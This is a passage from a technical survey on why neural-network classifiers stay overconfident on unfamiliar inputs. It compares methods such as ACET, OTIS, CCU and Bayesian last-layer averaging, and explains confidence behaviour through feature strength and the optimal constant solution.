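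Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, found that ACET's protection also depends on the shape of the region it searches. They trained ACET networks around uniform noise, with the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel, then attacked them within a differently shaped region, an ellipsoid based on how the training images vary. An attack succeeded if it found a point with higher confidence than the median for real test images. Attacks succeeded for 64.5% of the noise images on CIFAR-10 and for more than 95% on SVHN and CIFAR-100. When they trained ACET around a large collection of small photographs instead of noise, the success rates were 0%, 3% and 3.5%.

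The choice of training outliers also affects performance on realistic images. Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed outlier exposure, which resembles CEDA but uses unrelated photographs instead of noise. In Meinke and Hein's tests of distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 87.3% to 95.3%, whereas ACET scored 86.9%. But outlier exposure involves no worst-case search, and the attack on noise succeeded against it every time on all five datasets.

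### Blends of training images as outliers

Noise is easy to learn to reject, and large collections of unrelated photographs may not exist for every task. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes OTIS, a method that makes outliers by blending pairs of training images and trains the network to give the blends equal probabilities for all classes.

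The method chooses the pairs with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. First, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them) turns each training image into a code y_i, a list of 256 numbers for small images. The method then spreads random points z evenly over the space of codes and assigns each point to the code with the largest value of

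$$y_i \cdot z + h_i$$

OTIS adjusts the offsets h_i until every code receives the same share of the points. This divides the space into cells, one per training image. At a border between two cells, the assignment jumps from one image to another, and the jump is sharpest where the angle between the two codes is largest. OTIS keeps the 10% of borders with the largest angles. It mixes the two codes on either side in random proportions and decodes the mixture into an image that looks like a hybrid, such as part dog and part cat.

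The theory describes where the transport map jumps but doesn't prove that a classifier will be overconfident there. The evidence for overconfidence is experimental. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) of 0.91 on the blends, compared with 0.98 on real test photographs. Blends made without using the cell borders were less effective in training.

Tang and colleagues compared OTIS with earlier methods, including CODES and VOS. CODES also mixes classes, and VOS generates outliers from unlikely points among a network's internal features. The table gives test error and MMC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

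| Method | Test error | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Blurred noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 5.79% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| CEDA | 8.55% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| ACET | 6.87% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CODES | 7.73% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| VOS | 5.81% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
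| OTIS | 7.52% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Outlier exposure | 6.80% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

OTIS gave the lowest confidence on both sets of unfamiliar photographs, without using any outside images. On CIFAR-100, however, this did not make unfamiliar photographs easier to detect. Compared with normal training, the AUROC fell from 88.4% to 87.2%, and the false positive rate at 95% true positives fell only from 65.0% to 63.4%. Lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs helps detection only if confidence on familiar ones stays higher, and OTIS evidently lowered it on enough CIFAR-10 photographs to offset the benefit. For house numbers, the false positive rate fell from 59.5% to 1.2%.

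OTIS raised test error from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, despite the paper's claim that it does not sacrifice accuracy. The method also requires training an autoencoder and solving the transport problem before training the classifier.

On ImageNet, average confidence on real test photographs rose from 79.7% to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%, so the network became more overconfident on them. These figures imply an expected calibration error of at least 15%, but the paper reports less than 5% for every method, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. In the SVHN results, six of the nine networks have the same average confidence on noise as on real house numbers, to four digits, which looks like a copying error.

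ACET's MMC on blurred noise was also much higher here (0.65) than in Hein and colleagues' experiments (0.100). Either ACET is sensitive to small differences in how the noise is made, or the two implementations differ. Errors of this kind are probably too small to explain the improvement on house numbers, but the smaller differences between methods need independent replication.

### Adding a model of how common an input is

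Hein and colleagues considered combining a classifier with a generative model, but thought this less promising because generative models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. A year later, Meinke and Hein avoided this problem in their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), by using a simple density model whose behaviour far from the data they could calculate.

CCU treats every input as coming either from the familiar distribution, with density p_in, or from a distribution of outliers, with density p_out. If the input is familiar, the network's softmax probability p_y(x) applies. If it is an outlier, every one of the K classes gets 1/K. The final probability weighs the two cases by how likely they are:

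$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_y(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The number λ sets how common outliers are relative to familiar inputs, and the researchers set it to 1. Writing r for the ratio of p_in to λp_out, the probability becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{r\,p_y(x) + 1/K}{r + 1}$$

For a ten-class network that is completely certain of its label, the final confidence is 0.55 when the two cases are equally likely (r = 1) and 0.109 when the outlier case is a hundred times likelier. The formula doesn't change which class ranks first, so adding it to a network leaves the labels unchanged.

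The familiar and outlier densities are each a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, fitted together with the network. The guarantee depends on every outlier bump being wider than every familiar one. At a distance s from the centre, a familiar bump of width σ shrinks as exp(−s²/2σ²) and an outlier bump of width θ shrinks as exp(−s²/2θ²). If θ is larger, the outlier density shrinks more slowly and, far enough from the data, exceeds the familiar density. Meinke and Hein enforced this by keeping each θ at least twice the largest σ.

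For example, take one familiar bump and one outlier bump in two dimensions, with the same centre and widths of 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the ratio is

$$r = 4\,e^{-3s^2/8}$$

With ten classes and a network whose own confidence is 1 everywhere, the final confidence is 0.82 at the centre, 0.21 at a distance of 3, and 0.1003 at a distance of 5.

The general theorem gives a distance from the nearest training example beyond which no class can have a probability above (1 + ε)/K. In the example, a distance of about 4 units from the centre is enough for ε = 0.1, and about 5.3 for ε = 0.001. Hein and colleagues had proved this property for RBF networks and hoped to obtain it for other neural networks. CCU obtains it by combining the ReLU network with bumps much like those of an RBF network.

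A second result covers every point within a distance R of a chosen input x₀. No such point can be closer to the centre of a familiar bump than its distance from x₀ minus R, or farther from the centre of an outlier bump than its distance from x₀ plus R. In that whole ball, therefore, r is at most

$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \exp\left(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2 / 2\sigma_k^2\right)}{\lambda \sum_l \beta_l \exp\left(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2 / 2\theta_l^2\right)}$$

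where μ_k and ν_l are the centres of the bumps and α_k and β_l are their heights. Putting b in place of r, with p_y(x) = 1, gives an upper limit on confidence throughout the ball. The distance d takes into account how the training images vary.

Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images for each of five datasets. Around each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times that of an even split across the classes. They then searched those balls for confident points, using 500 gradient steps and 50 random starts. The search always succeeded against normal networks and ensembles of five networks, but never against CCU. CCU's result follows from how they chose the balls, so it confirms the proof but doesn't test how CCU behaves elsewhere. The other methods' failures are more informative, because those methods usually gave the same noise low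 scores before the search.

### What the density guarantee leaves uncovered

The guarantee covers inputs where the outlier density is much higher than the familiar density. Where the familiar density is higher, CCU largely keeps the network's own confidence, whether or not the input belongs to any class. A sum of 100 bumps is a crude model of photographs, so it is unlikely to distinguish a raccoon from a dog.

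On CIFAR-100 photographs, Meinke and Hein's CIFAR-10 network, trained with their method CCU, reached an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for normal training. But outlier exposure did slightly better without a density model. Both methods used photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as training outliers, so the improvement probably came from those photographs rather than the density model. It may also have depended on the choice of photographs, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from that collection. When Tang and colleagues used CCU with the same collection but without the images that overlap with CIFAR, its AUROC was only 82.4%, below the 88.4% of their normal network. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the lower result.

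The guarantee doesn't help with adversarial examples, because they lie close to real images. Tang and colleagues reported that the same CCU network had an average confidence of 0.98 on these examples.

CCU also gave low confidence to some ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, 529 of the 10,000 test photographs received a confidence below 0.11, and on CIFAR-100, 130 received a confidence below 0.011. MNIST had no such images. The low confidence does not change the photographs' labels, but a system that discarded low-confidence inputs would discard these photographs along with the noise.

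The formula preserves the ranking of the classes, but training the network jointly with the densities and outliers can change what it learns. CCU's test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for normal training, although Meinke and Hein describe it as having no loss in test accuracy. Tang and colleagues used noise instead of photographs as outliers and got a test error of 50.7% on CIFAR-100, more than twice that of normal training, though the error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Prediction takes little extra computation, only the distances to 200 centres. Each training batch needs as many outliers as familiar images.

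### Averaging over uncertain weights

Training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the training data almost as well. They agree near the data because they have to, and may disagree elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network makes use of this by averaging predictions over a probability distribution of weights:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{data})\; d\theta$$

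Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss, and narrower where the effect is larger. The method works on an existing network without retraining, and the simplest version treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

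With two classes, the network needs only one logit, and the probability of the first class is the logistic function σ of that logit. Uncertain weights make the logit uncertain too. If it has mean m and variance v, the probit approximation, which swaps the logistic function for the similar cumulative curve of a normal distribution, gives

$$p \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

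A larger variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but not past it, because the sign of m doesn't change. So in the two-class case, every input keeps its label.

Far from the data, the last hidden layer's values grow in proportion to t, the factor that multiplies the input. The logit is a weighted sum of these values, so its mean grows as t, and its variance as t². Suppose the mean is exactly t and the variance exactly t². Then

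$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+\pi t^2/8}} \;\to\; \sqrt{8/\pi} \approx 1.596, \qquad \sigma(1.596) \approx 0.83$$

At t = 5, an ordinary network has a confidence of 0.993 and the averaged one 0.82. At t = 20, the ordinary network's confidence is practically 1, while the averaged network's has levelled off at 0.83. The exact integral levels off at 0.84 because, far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives one class or the other a probability near 1, and 84% of the settings favour the first class.

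The level depends on how uncertain the weights are. If the standard deviation of the logit is three times its mean, confidence levels off at 0.63, but if it is a fifth of the mean, confidence levels off at 0.9997. For uncertainty in the last layer, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where μ is the list of trained weights and λ_min is the variance of the weights in their least uncertain direction. This is always below 1, but it can be so close to 1 that the guarantee has no practical value.

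In the experiments with two classes, the researchers multiplied uniform noise images by 100. Normal networks had an average confidence of at least 0.988 on these images, and last-layer averaging lowered it to between 0.506 and 0.675. It also lowered average confidence on real test images, from 0.999 to 0.794 for two hard-to-distinguish MNIST digits and from 0.994 to 0.807 for two SVHN digits. The labels stayed the same, so most of this lost confidence had been justified.

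Part of this trade-off comes from the prior variance, a setting the user must choose that controls how widely the weights can vary. Raising it lowers confidence everywhere. The researchers chose it by balancing confidence on real images against uncertainty on uniform noise, and tested on scaled-up versions of the same kind of noise.

The theorems cover only two classes, but the experiments also included networks with ten or more classes. The table gives the MMC for averaging over the last layer and for a Kronecker-factored approximation, which averages over all layers and takes more computation.

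| Trained on | Test images | Normal | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.587 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.430 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.476 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |

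With last-layer averaging on MNIST, confidence on distant noise stayed at 0.999, higher than on real digits, and the AUROC was 9.6%. This contradicts Kristiadi and colleagues' statement that all the Bayesian methods perform well on such noise. On CIFAR-10, last-layer averaging worked better than the method that needs more computation.

Confidence on nearby unfamiliar images also fell, although the theorems don't predict this. Detection again improved much less than confidence fell. Last-layer averaging raised the AUROC for house numbers from 95.8% to 96.4% and for classrooms from 91.9% to 92.7%. The researchers also applied it to networks trained with ACET or outlier exposure, and report that the combination performed well on both nearby images and distant noise.

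Last-layer averaging adds little computing time. Fitting the Gaussian for the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Averaging over all layers took 151 seconds for the same predictions.

### Lowering the limit to one half

The 0.83 limit arises because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. Confidence falls to 0.5 only if the variance grows faster than t². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units.

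With a single input x, imagine ReLU units that switch on at evenly spaced points c along the positive axis. Each has an independent random weight with a mean of zero. A unit that switches on at c contributes an amount proportional to (x − c)² to the variance at x. As the units become more numerous and their weights correspondingly smaller, the total becomes an integral:

$$s^2 \int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc = \frac{s^2 x^3}{3}$$

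where s² sets the overall size. The variance grows as the cube of the distance because moving outwards both increases the output of the units that are already on and switches on new ones. A finite network eventually runs out of new units, so its variance grows only as the square.

Adding this variance with s = 1 to the worked example gives

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\left(t^2 + \frac{t^3}{3}\right)}} \;\to\; 0$$

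so confidence tends to 0.5. It does so slowly, with values of 0.68 at t = 10, 0.57 at t = 100 and 0.52 at t = 1,000. A larger s speeds this up. With K classes, each logit gets its own independent random function, and confidence tends to 1/K.

A mirrored set of units covers the negative axis, and with several inputs the method averages the variances from the separate components. This average therefore grows even if only one component becomes extreme, such as the date in Hoffmann and Klein's predictions of disease. The random functions have a mean of zero, so the average logits don't change. Predictions near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie after centring and scaling, also hardly change, because the added variance there is almost zero. This makes the extension easy to add to a trained Bayesian network.

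The method is limited on images because the added variance depends only on the size of each input component. A photograph of a raccoon gets about as much added variance as a photograph of a dog with similar pixel values. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the random functions to the network's internal representations, where unfamiliar objects may stand out more than they do in raw pixels. The proof that the network approaches equal confidence in every class applies only as inputs become extreme.

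### Whether a fixed level of uncertainty is enough

Ulmer and Cinà apply their negative conclusion about uncertainty scores to Bayesian networks as well as ensembles, since both average the predictions of several weight settings. Their mathematics largely agrees with that of *Being Bayesian*, although the conclusions seem to conflict. Both papers find that uncertainty levels off far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues consider it a success that confidence levels off below 1, while Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector to keep becoming more uncertain as the input moves away.

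By that standard, a level of 0.83 is a failure, because the score is the same at a distance of 20 as at 20,000. Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this by plotting how quickly a network's uncertainty changes from point to point. Away from the data, the rate drops to almost zero except along the boundaries between classes. Detection, however, only requires distant inputs to score below familiar ones, which is possible with a constant score if it is low enough.

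In the two-class MNIST experiment, last-layer averaging gave distant noise a confidence of 0.675 and real digits 0.794, and the AUROC was 99.6%. With all ten digits, confidence was 0.999 on noise and 0.984 on real digits, and detection failed almost completely. Ulmer and Cinà are therefore right that averaging does not guarantee detection in general, though it can work well in particular cases. Their argument does not apply to the infinite-feature extension, because it requires the network to have finitely many linear regions, and a function with infinitely many ReLU units has no final region.

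Ulmer and colleagues' concern began with hospital data, where the patients a model should flag may differ only moderately from the training patients. In an earlier study of medical records, they had found that methods designed to measure uncertainty struggled to detect clinically relevant groups of unfamiliar patients. Meinke and Hein's image tests also showed little benefit from averaging predictions. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones was 87.3% for a normal network, 88.2% for an ensemble of five, and 78.6% for Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates Bayesian averaging by switching off random units during prediction. The dropout network had a different architecture and twice the error rate on CIFAR-10, so its weaker classification may account for part of that gap.

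## How confidence behaves on unfamiliar but realistic inputs, 2016 to 2026

When a classifier is given an ordinary photograph of something absent from its training data, its confidence usually falls, though often only partly, and researchers now have a fairly good explanation of why. This behavior can't be inferred from the theorem about ReLU networks or from fooling images, because the theorem concerns inputs multiplied without limit and fooling images come from a search for high confidence.

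### Noise and unfamiliar images in 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and gave it Gaussian noise. Its confidence averaged 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the test digits it misclassified.

Real digits usually scored even higher, with an AUROC of 90%. The same was true, to varying degrees, in all the paper's image and text comparisons, some of which appear below.

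| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 61% |

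The film-review classifier has only two labels, positive and negative, so its confidence can't fall below 50%, and 62% is close to that minimum. The last row comes from a network that labels words by part of speech. Blogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers, so many of its confident answers were presumably right even though the source was unfamiliar.

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading at face value but still useful for ranking inputs.

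### Confidence on unfamiliar photographs in 2026

Tang and colleagues measured normally trained networks as a baseline for their method. The table shows average confidence on each network's own test images and on the real unfamiliar images that drew the lowest and highest confidence.

| Training data | Familiar | Lowest unfamiliar set | Highest unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.7% | 35.8% (iNaturalist) | 48.3% (Places) |
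| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 48.3% (house numbers) | 57.4% (textures) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 77.2% (classrooms) | 86.3% (textures) |
| House numbers | 98.4% | 66.8% (classrooms) | 75.4% (CIFAR-100) |
| MNIST | 99.5% | 26.6% (textures) | 82.2% (letters) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 97.0% | 77.9% (digits) | 94.3% (textures) |

Confidence was lower on every unfamiliar set than on familiar images, but still far above an even split, which would be 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The drop is of limited use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On ImageNet, many familiar photographs also get low confidence, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs also accepts 53% to 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

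These recent measurements used older networks. The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, so the results may not hold for vision transformers on the same photographs.

Confidence on noise also depends heavily on the network. Tang and colleagues' MNIST classifier, a convolutional LeNet, had an average confidence of 27% on uniform noise, compared with 83% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's fully connected one. Some of that gap may come from how each group scaled its noise, but the results suggest that trained classifiers are not always nearly certain about noise.

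### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that falling confidence is one case of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, they argue, a network's output tends towards the answer it would give if it had to ignore its input altogether. They call this the optimal constant solution:

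$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here L is the loss the network was trained on, and f is a single output used for all N training examples. With cross-entropy, the best constant output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the least confident answer possible. For a network that predicts a number and is trained on squared error, the best constant output is the average label.

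The constant prediction has low confidence only if the training labels are balanced. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set are labeled healthy, a network that reverted completely to its constant prediction would label every unfamiliar scan healthy with 95% confidence.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the photographs and the ImageNet networks on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. The other six test sets contained household objects in different visual styles, new subtypes of the training classes (two sets), skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by other users. The image models were ResNets and a VGG-style convolutional network, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

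For each test set, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could tell it from the training data, on a scale where 0.5 means indistinguishable and 1 means perfectly separable. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant prediction. For cross-entropy, they measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. With ten balanced classes, the divergence is 2.30 for a completely certain prediction, 1.61 for one split evenly between two classes, and 0 for one split evenly across all ten.

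Predictions came closer to the constant as test sets became easier to tell apart from the training data. This trend held fairly consistently across loss functions, architectures, and both image and text data. Predictions can remain far from the constant, though. Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged at least 77% confidence on unfamiliar photographs, where the constant would give 10%.

Two features of the tests also limit what we can conclude from them about rubbish inputs. Most of the images still showed one of the trained classes, in an unusual style or condition, so few of them test how a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds responds to a raccoon. The researchers also kept only the Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, so this selection alone would move the predictions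 towards the constant.

### Why features shrink

The proposed mechanism has two parts. In the last layer of a classifier, the logits are

$$f(x) = W z + b$$

where z is the list of final-layer features, W holds the weights and b is a list of constants called biases. If an unfamiliar image produces weak features, Wz is small and b dominates. If b by itself encodes how common each class was in training, the output is then close to the optimal constant solution.

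To check the first part, Kang and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by increasing angles and added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the signal Wz shrank as the distortion grew, and it shrank more with each layer. This appears to happen because a trained weight matrix responds strongly to a small number of directions in feature space. The features of familiar images lie mostly along those directions, but the features of distorted images fell increasingly outside them, so the next layer passed less of them on.

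For the second part, the researchers replaced the features near the end of the network with zeros. The network's output then closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found the same shrinkage in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when it was shown sketches and renditions.

In networks that predict a number along with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, towards the large value that the constant solution has. This counts against the simpler explanation that outputs of every kind get smaller on such inputs. In a classifier, the two explanations would look the same.

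*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports a similar observation in a classifier limited to two final-layer features so that they could be plotted directly. Even with plain cross-entropy training, unfamiliar images clustered near the origin instead of spreading along the boundaries between classes.

Kang and colleagues also offer a theory for two-class ReLU networks trained by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. In deep and wide networks, each layer comes to respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little component in that direction at any layer, the output is small. The theorem doesn't show that this happens for unfamiliar inputs, which remains a hypothesis supported by the measurements. Under the theory, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary, so it matches the overall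 class frequencies only if those examples do.

### When confidence doesn't fall

The paper reports two exceptions. Adversarial examples made from MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method were easy to tell from ordinary digits, yet the network's predictions on them were farther from the constant than its predictions on the originals. Their feature vectors were also longer in every layer.

The other exception, which involved no search, came from a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. It behaved as expected when the researchers blurred the faces. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the network's features grew, and its predictions moved away from the constant and toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

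That explanation seems plausible. Blur removes the detail that features respond to, whereas speckle can add something that resembles it. Confidence would then fall only when an input lacks what the network detects, however strange the input is. Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, for instance, was more confident on blurred noise (92%) than on its own test photographs (83%).

Kang and colleagues also tried to use this tendency. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The optimal constant prediction is 0 for declining and −3.5 for each label, because a fixed guess is right one time in ten. The network declined more often as the photographs got noisier, although it had not been trained on noisy ones.

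They compared it with an ordinary classifier that always had to pick a label, which made the contrast larger than necessary. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so anyone using the ordinary classifier could have rejected answers below that confidence. The experiment still shows that the choice of loss determines which answer a network falls back on.

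### Strength and familiarity of features

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) asked why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images as well as it does. It reached an AUROC of 75% to 99% across published benchmarks, although the usual argument implies that it should do no better than guessing. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically improved on it by only 1 to 5 points.

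Their answer depends on the direction of the features as well as their length. Ignoring biases, the logit for class k is

$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where θ_k is the angle between the features and that class's weights. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length that point as far away from one another as possible, because this arrangement minimizes the loss. Assuming it holds exactly, that the weight vectors have length 1, and that the features point equally far from every class except the nearest, confidence becomes

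$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\lVert z \rVert \left(c + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)}$$

The length ‖z‖ is the strength of the features. The cosine of the smallest angle, c, measures how familiar their combination is and equals 1 when the features line up exactly with one class.

In a ten-class problem, a familiar image with ‖z‖ = 10 and c = 1 gets a confidence of 0.9999. An unfamiliar image whose features are just as strong but in an odd combination, with c = 0.5, still gets 0.98. If the features are also weak, with ‖z‖ = 2, confidence drops to 0.27. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumptions are strong, so it is better for building intuition than for prediction.

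Researchers tested how much the arrangement of the final-layer weights matters by fixing those weights in various positions in small networks and training everything else on three classes of digits. All the networks classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread weights, or weights left free to become so, were good at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

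The arrangement doesn't help when an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final features as a familiar one, because no rule applied to those features can separate the two. Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing softmax scores with a density model of the final features. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs.

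On average, the softmax score fell 11.6 points short of a perfect AUROC. The density model recovered 4.2 of those points. The researchers attribute that part of the shortfall to unfamiliar images landing in regions of high confidence and to overlap among the training classes, and the remaining 7.4 points to features that unfamiliar and familiar images share. The split varied sharply by dataset. The density model recovered 3.2 points for digits and left 0.5, and it recovered 9.7 for clothing and left 1.5. For CIFAR-100, it recovered only 2.0 points and left 17.5.

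The 7.4 figure is probably too high, because it includes anything a better density model would have caught. But for photographs the difference is large enough that a boundary drawn tightly around each class in the final layer would still let in many unfamiliar images, because the network has already discarded the information that set them apart.

Richer features improve the results. When a network was first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite images, medical images, pets, flowers or bean plants, the softmax score averaged 99.5% and the density model 100%. This was a fairly easy test because those five subjects look very different from one another.

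### How both pictures can hold

A classifier's confidence can rise to 1 far from the training data and still fall on unfamiliar images, because the two findings concern different changes to the input. The first relies on the result that ReLU networks become linear along rays, which applies when a single image is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Kang et al. and Pearce et al. compare different images whose pixel values have about the same overall magnitude.

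Xu and colleagues showed how soon networks become linear along rays from the origin and studied when this linear continuation is correct. It is correct if the true function is linear and the training data covers every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one component of the input never varied in training, or when several took only negative values. Xu and colleagues compare these gaps in the training data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

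A photograph of an unfamiliar object lies at an ordinary distance from the origin, but in a direction that the training data didn't cover. Linearity describes how the classifier's logits change as the photograph's pixel values grow, but not the logits for the original photograph. Those may be close together, because few features activate.

The formula from the previous section shows both effects. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by five also multiplies every active feature by five and leaves the direction of the feature vector unchanged. The unfamiliar image with ‖z‖ = 2 and c = 0.5 had a confidence of 0.27. Multiplying its pixels by five raises ‖z‖ to 10 and the confidence to 0.98, and multiplying them by ten raises the confidence to 0.99996. Even if an image's features are weak, confidence approaches 1 as the image is scaled up, unless the features are exactly zero.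 Kang and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since it covers only inputs of length 1 or less.

Rocha and colleagues also try to reconcile the findings, and give three reasons why a network's output might approach a constant. Softmax outputs are bounded, normalization layers keep features bounded, and in high dimensions the output for a distant input depends on little more than the network's biases. The first reason doesn't explain low confidence, because a bounded softmax output can still tend to 1, as Hein and colleagues proved. Normalization does limit growth along a ray, as Ziomek and colleagues showed for infinitely wide networks. But Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and neither, and found similar shrinkage in all three. That leaves the third reason, weak features, as the main explanation.

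Rocha and colleagues add that a constant output may be more dangerous than one that grows absurdly large, because people are less likely to suspect it. This seems right when a model predicts an age or a price. For a classifier with balanced classes, however, the constant output has low confidence, so a confidence threshold can flag it.

The same question of direction arises for tabular foundation models, which are transformers that take a table of labelled rows as input and predict labels for new rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that such a model gives every very distant row the same prediction, so its accuracy on those rows is the share that have the predicted label. The proof assumes that attention weighs all the labelled rows almost equally for a distant row. That may hold for a row that resembles none of them, but it could fail for a row with enormous values, because attention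 weights are computed with exponentials and a larger input can concentrate them on a single labelled row unless the model rescales the input first.

### What a search for high confidence changes

The averages above describe images collected without using the network. A search that uses the network at every step can both strengthen an image's features and align them with a class, while keeping every pixel in the valid range. Kang and colleagues' adversarial digits show the strengthening, since their feature vectors were longer than those of ordinary digits.

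Small changes to noise can greatly increase a classifier's confidence. Tang and colleagues' MNIST network had an average confidence of 27% on uniform noise, but 95% on noise adjusted within a small range to increase that confidence.

Drawing many images at random and keeping the highest-scoring ones is a form of search. Pearce and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, a format with 2⁸¹ possible images. They then drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) images at random and looked at the five that scored highest for each digit. All were noisy but had features resembling those of the digit.

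The researchers take this as evidence that the network filters the whole input space for the features of its classes. The result suggests that high confidence depends on something digit-like, which is consistent with the fragments of stitching and buttons in the images evolved in 2014. But the sample contains only about one in 10¹⁶ of the possible images, and a directed search can reach images that random draws would almost never produce.

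## Confident answers to nonsense text and to noise, blank or missing images, 2018 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that choose one label for one picture. Models that read text, match captions to images or answer questions in sentences also respond confidently to meaningless input. Unlike an image classifier, many of these models take a second input, usually a question or a passage of text, so they may give an unfounded answer by ignoring the meaningless input and relying on the other one.

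### Questions reduced to a word or two

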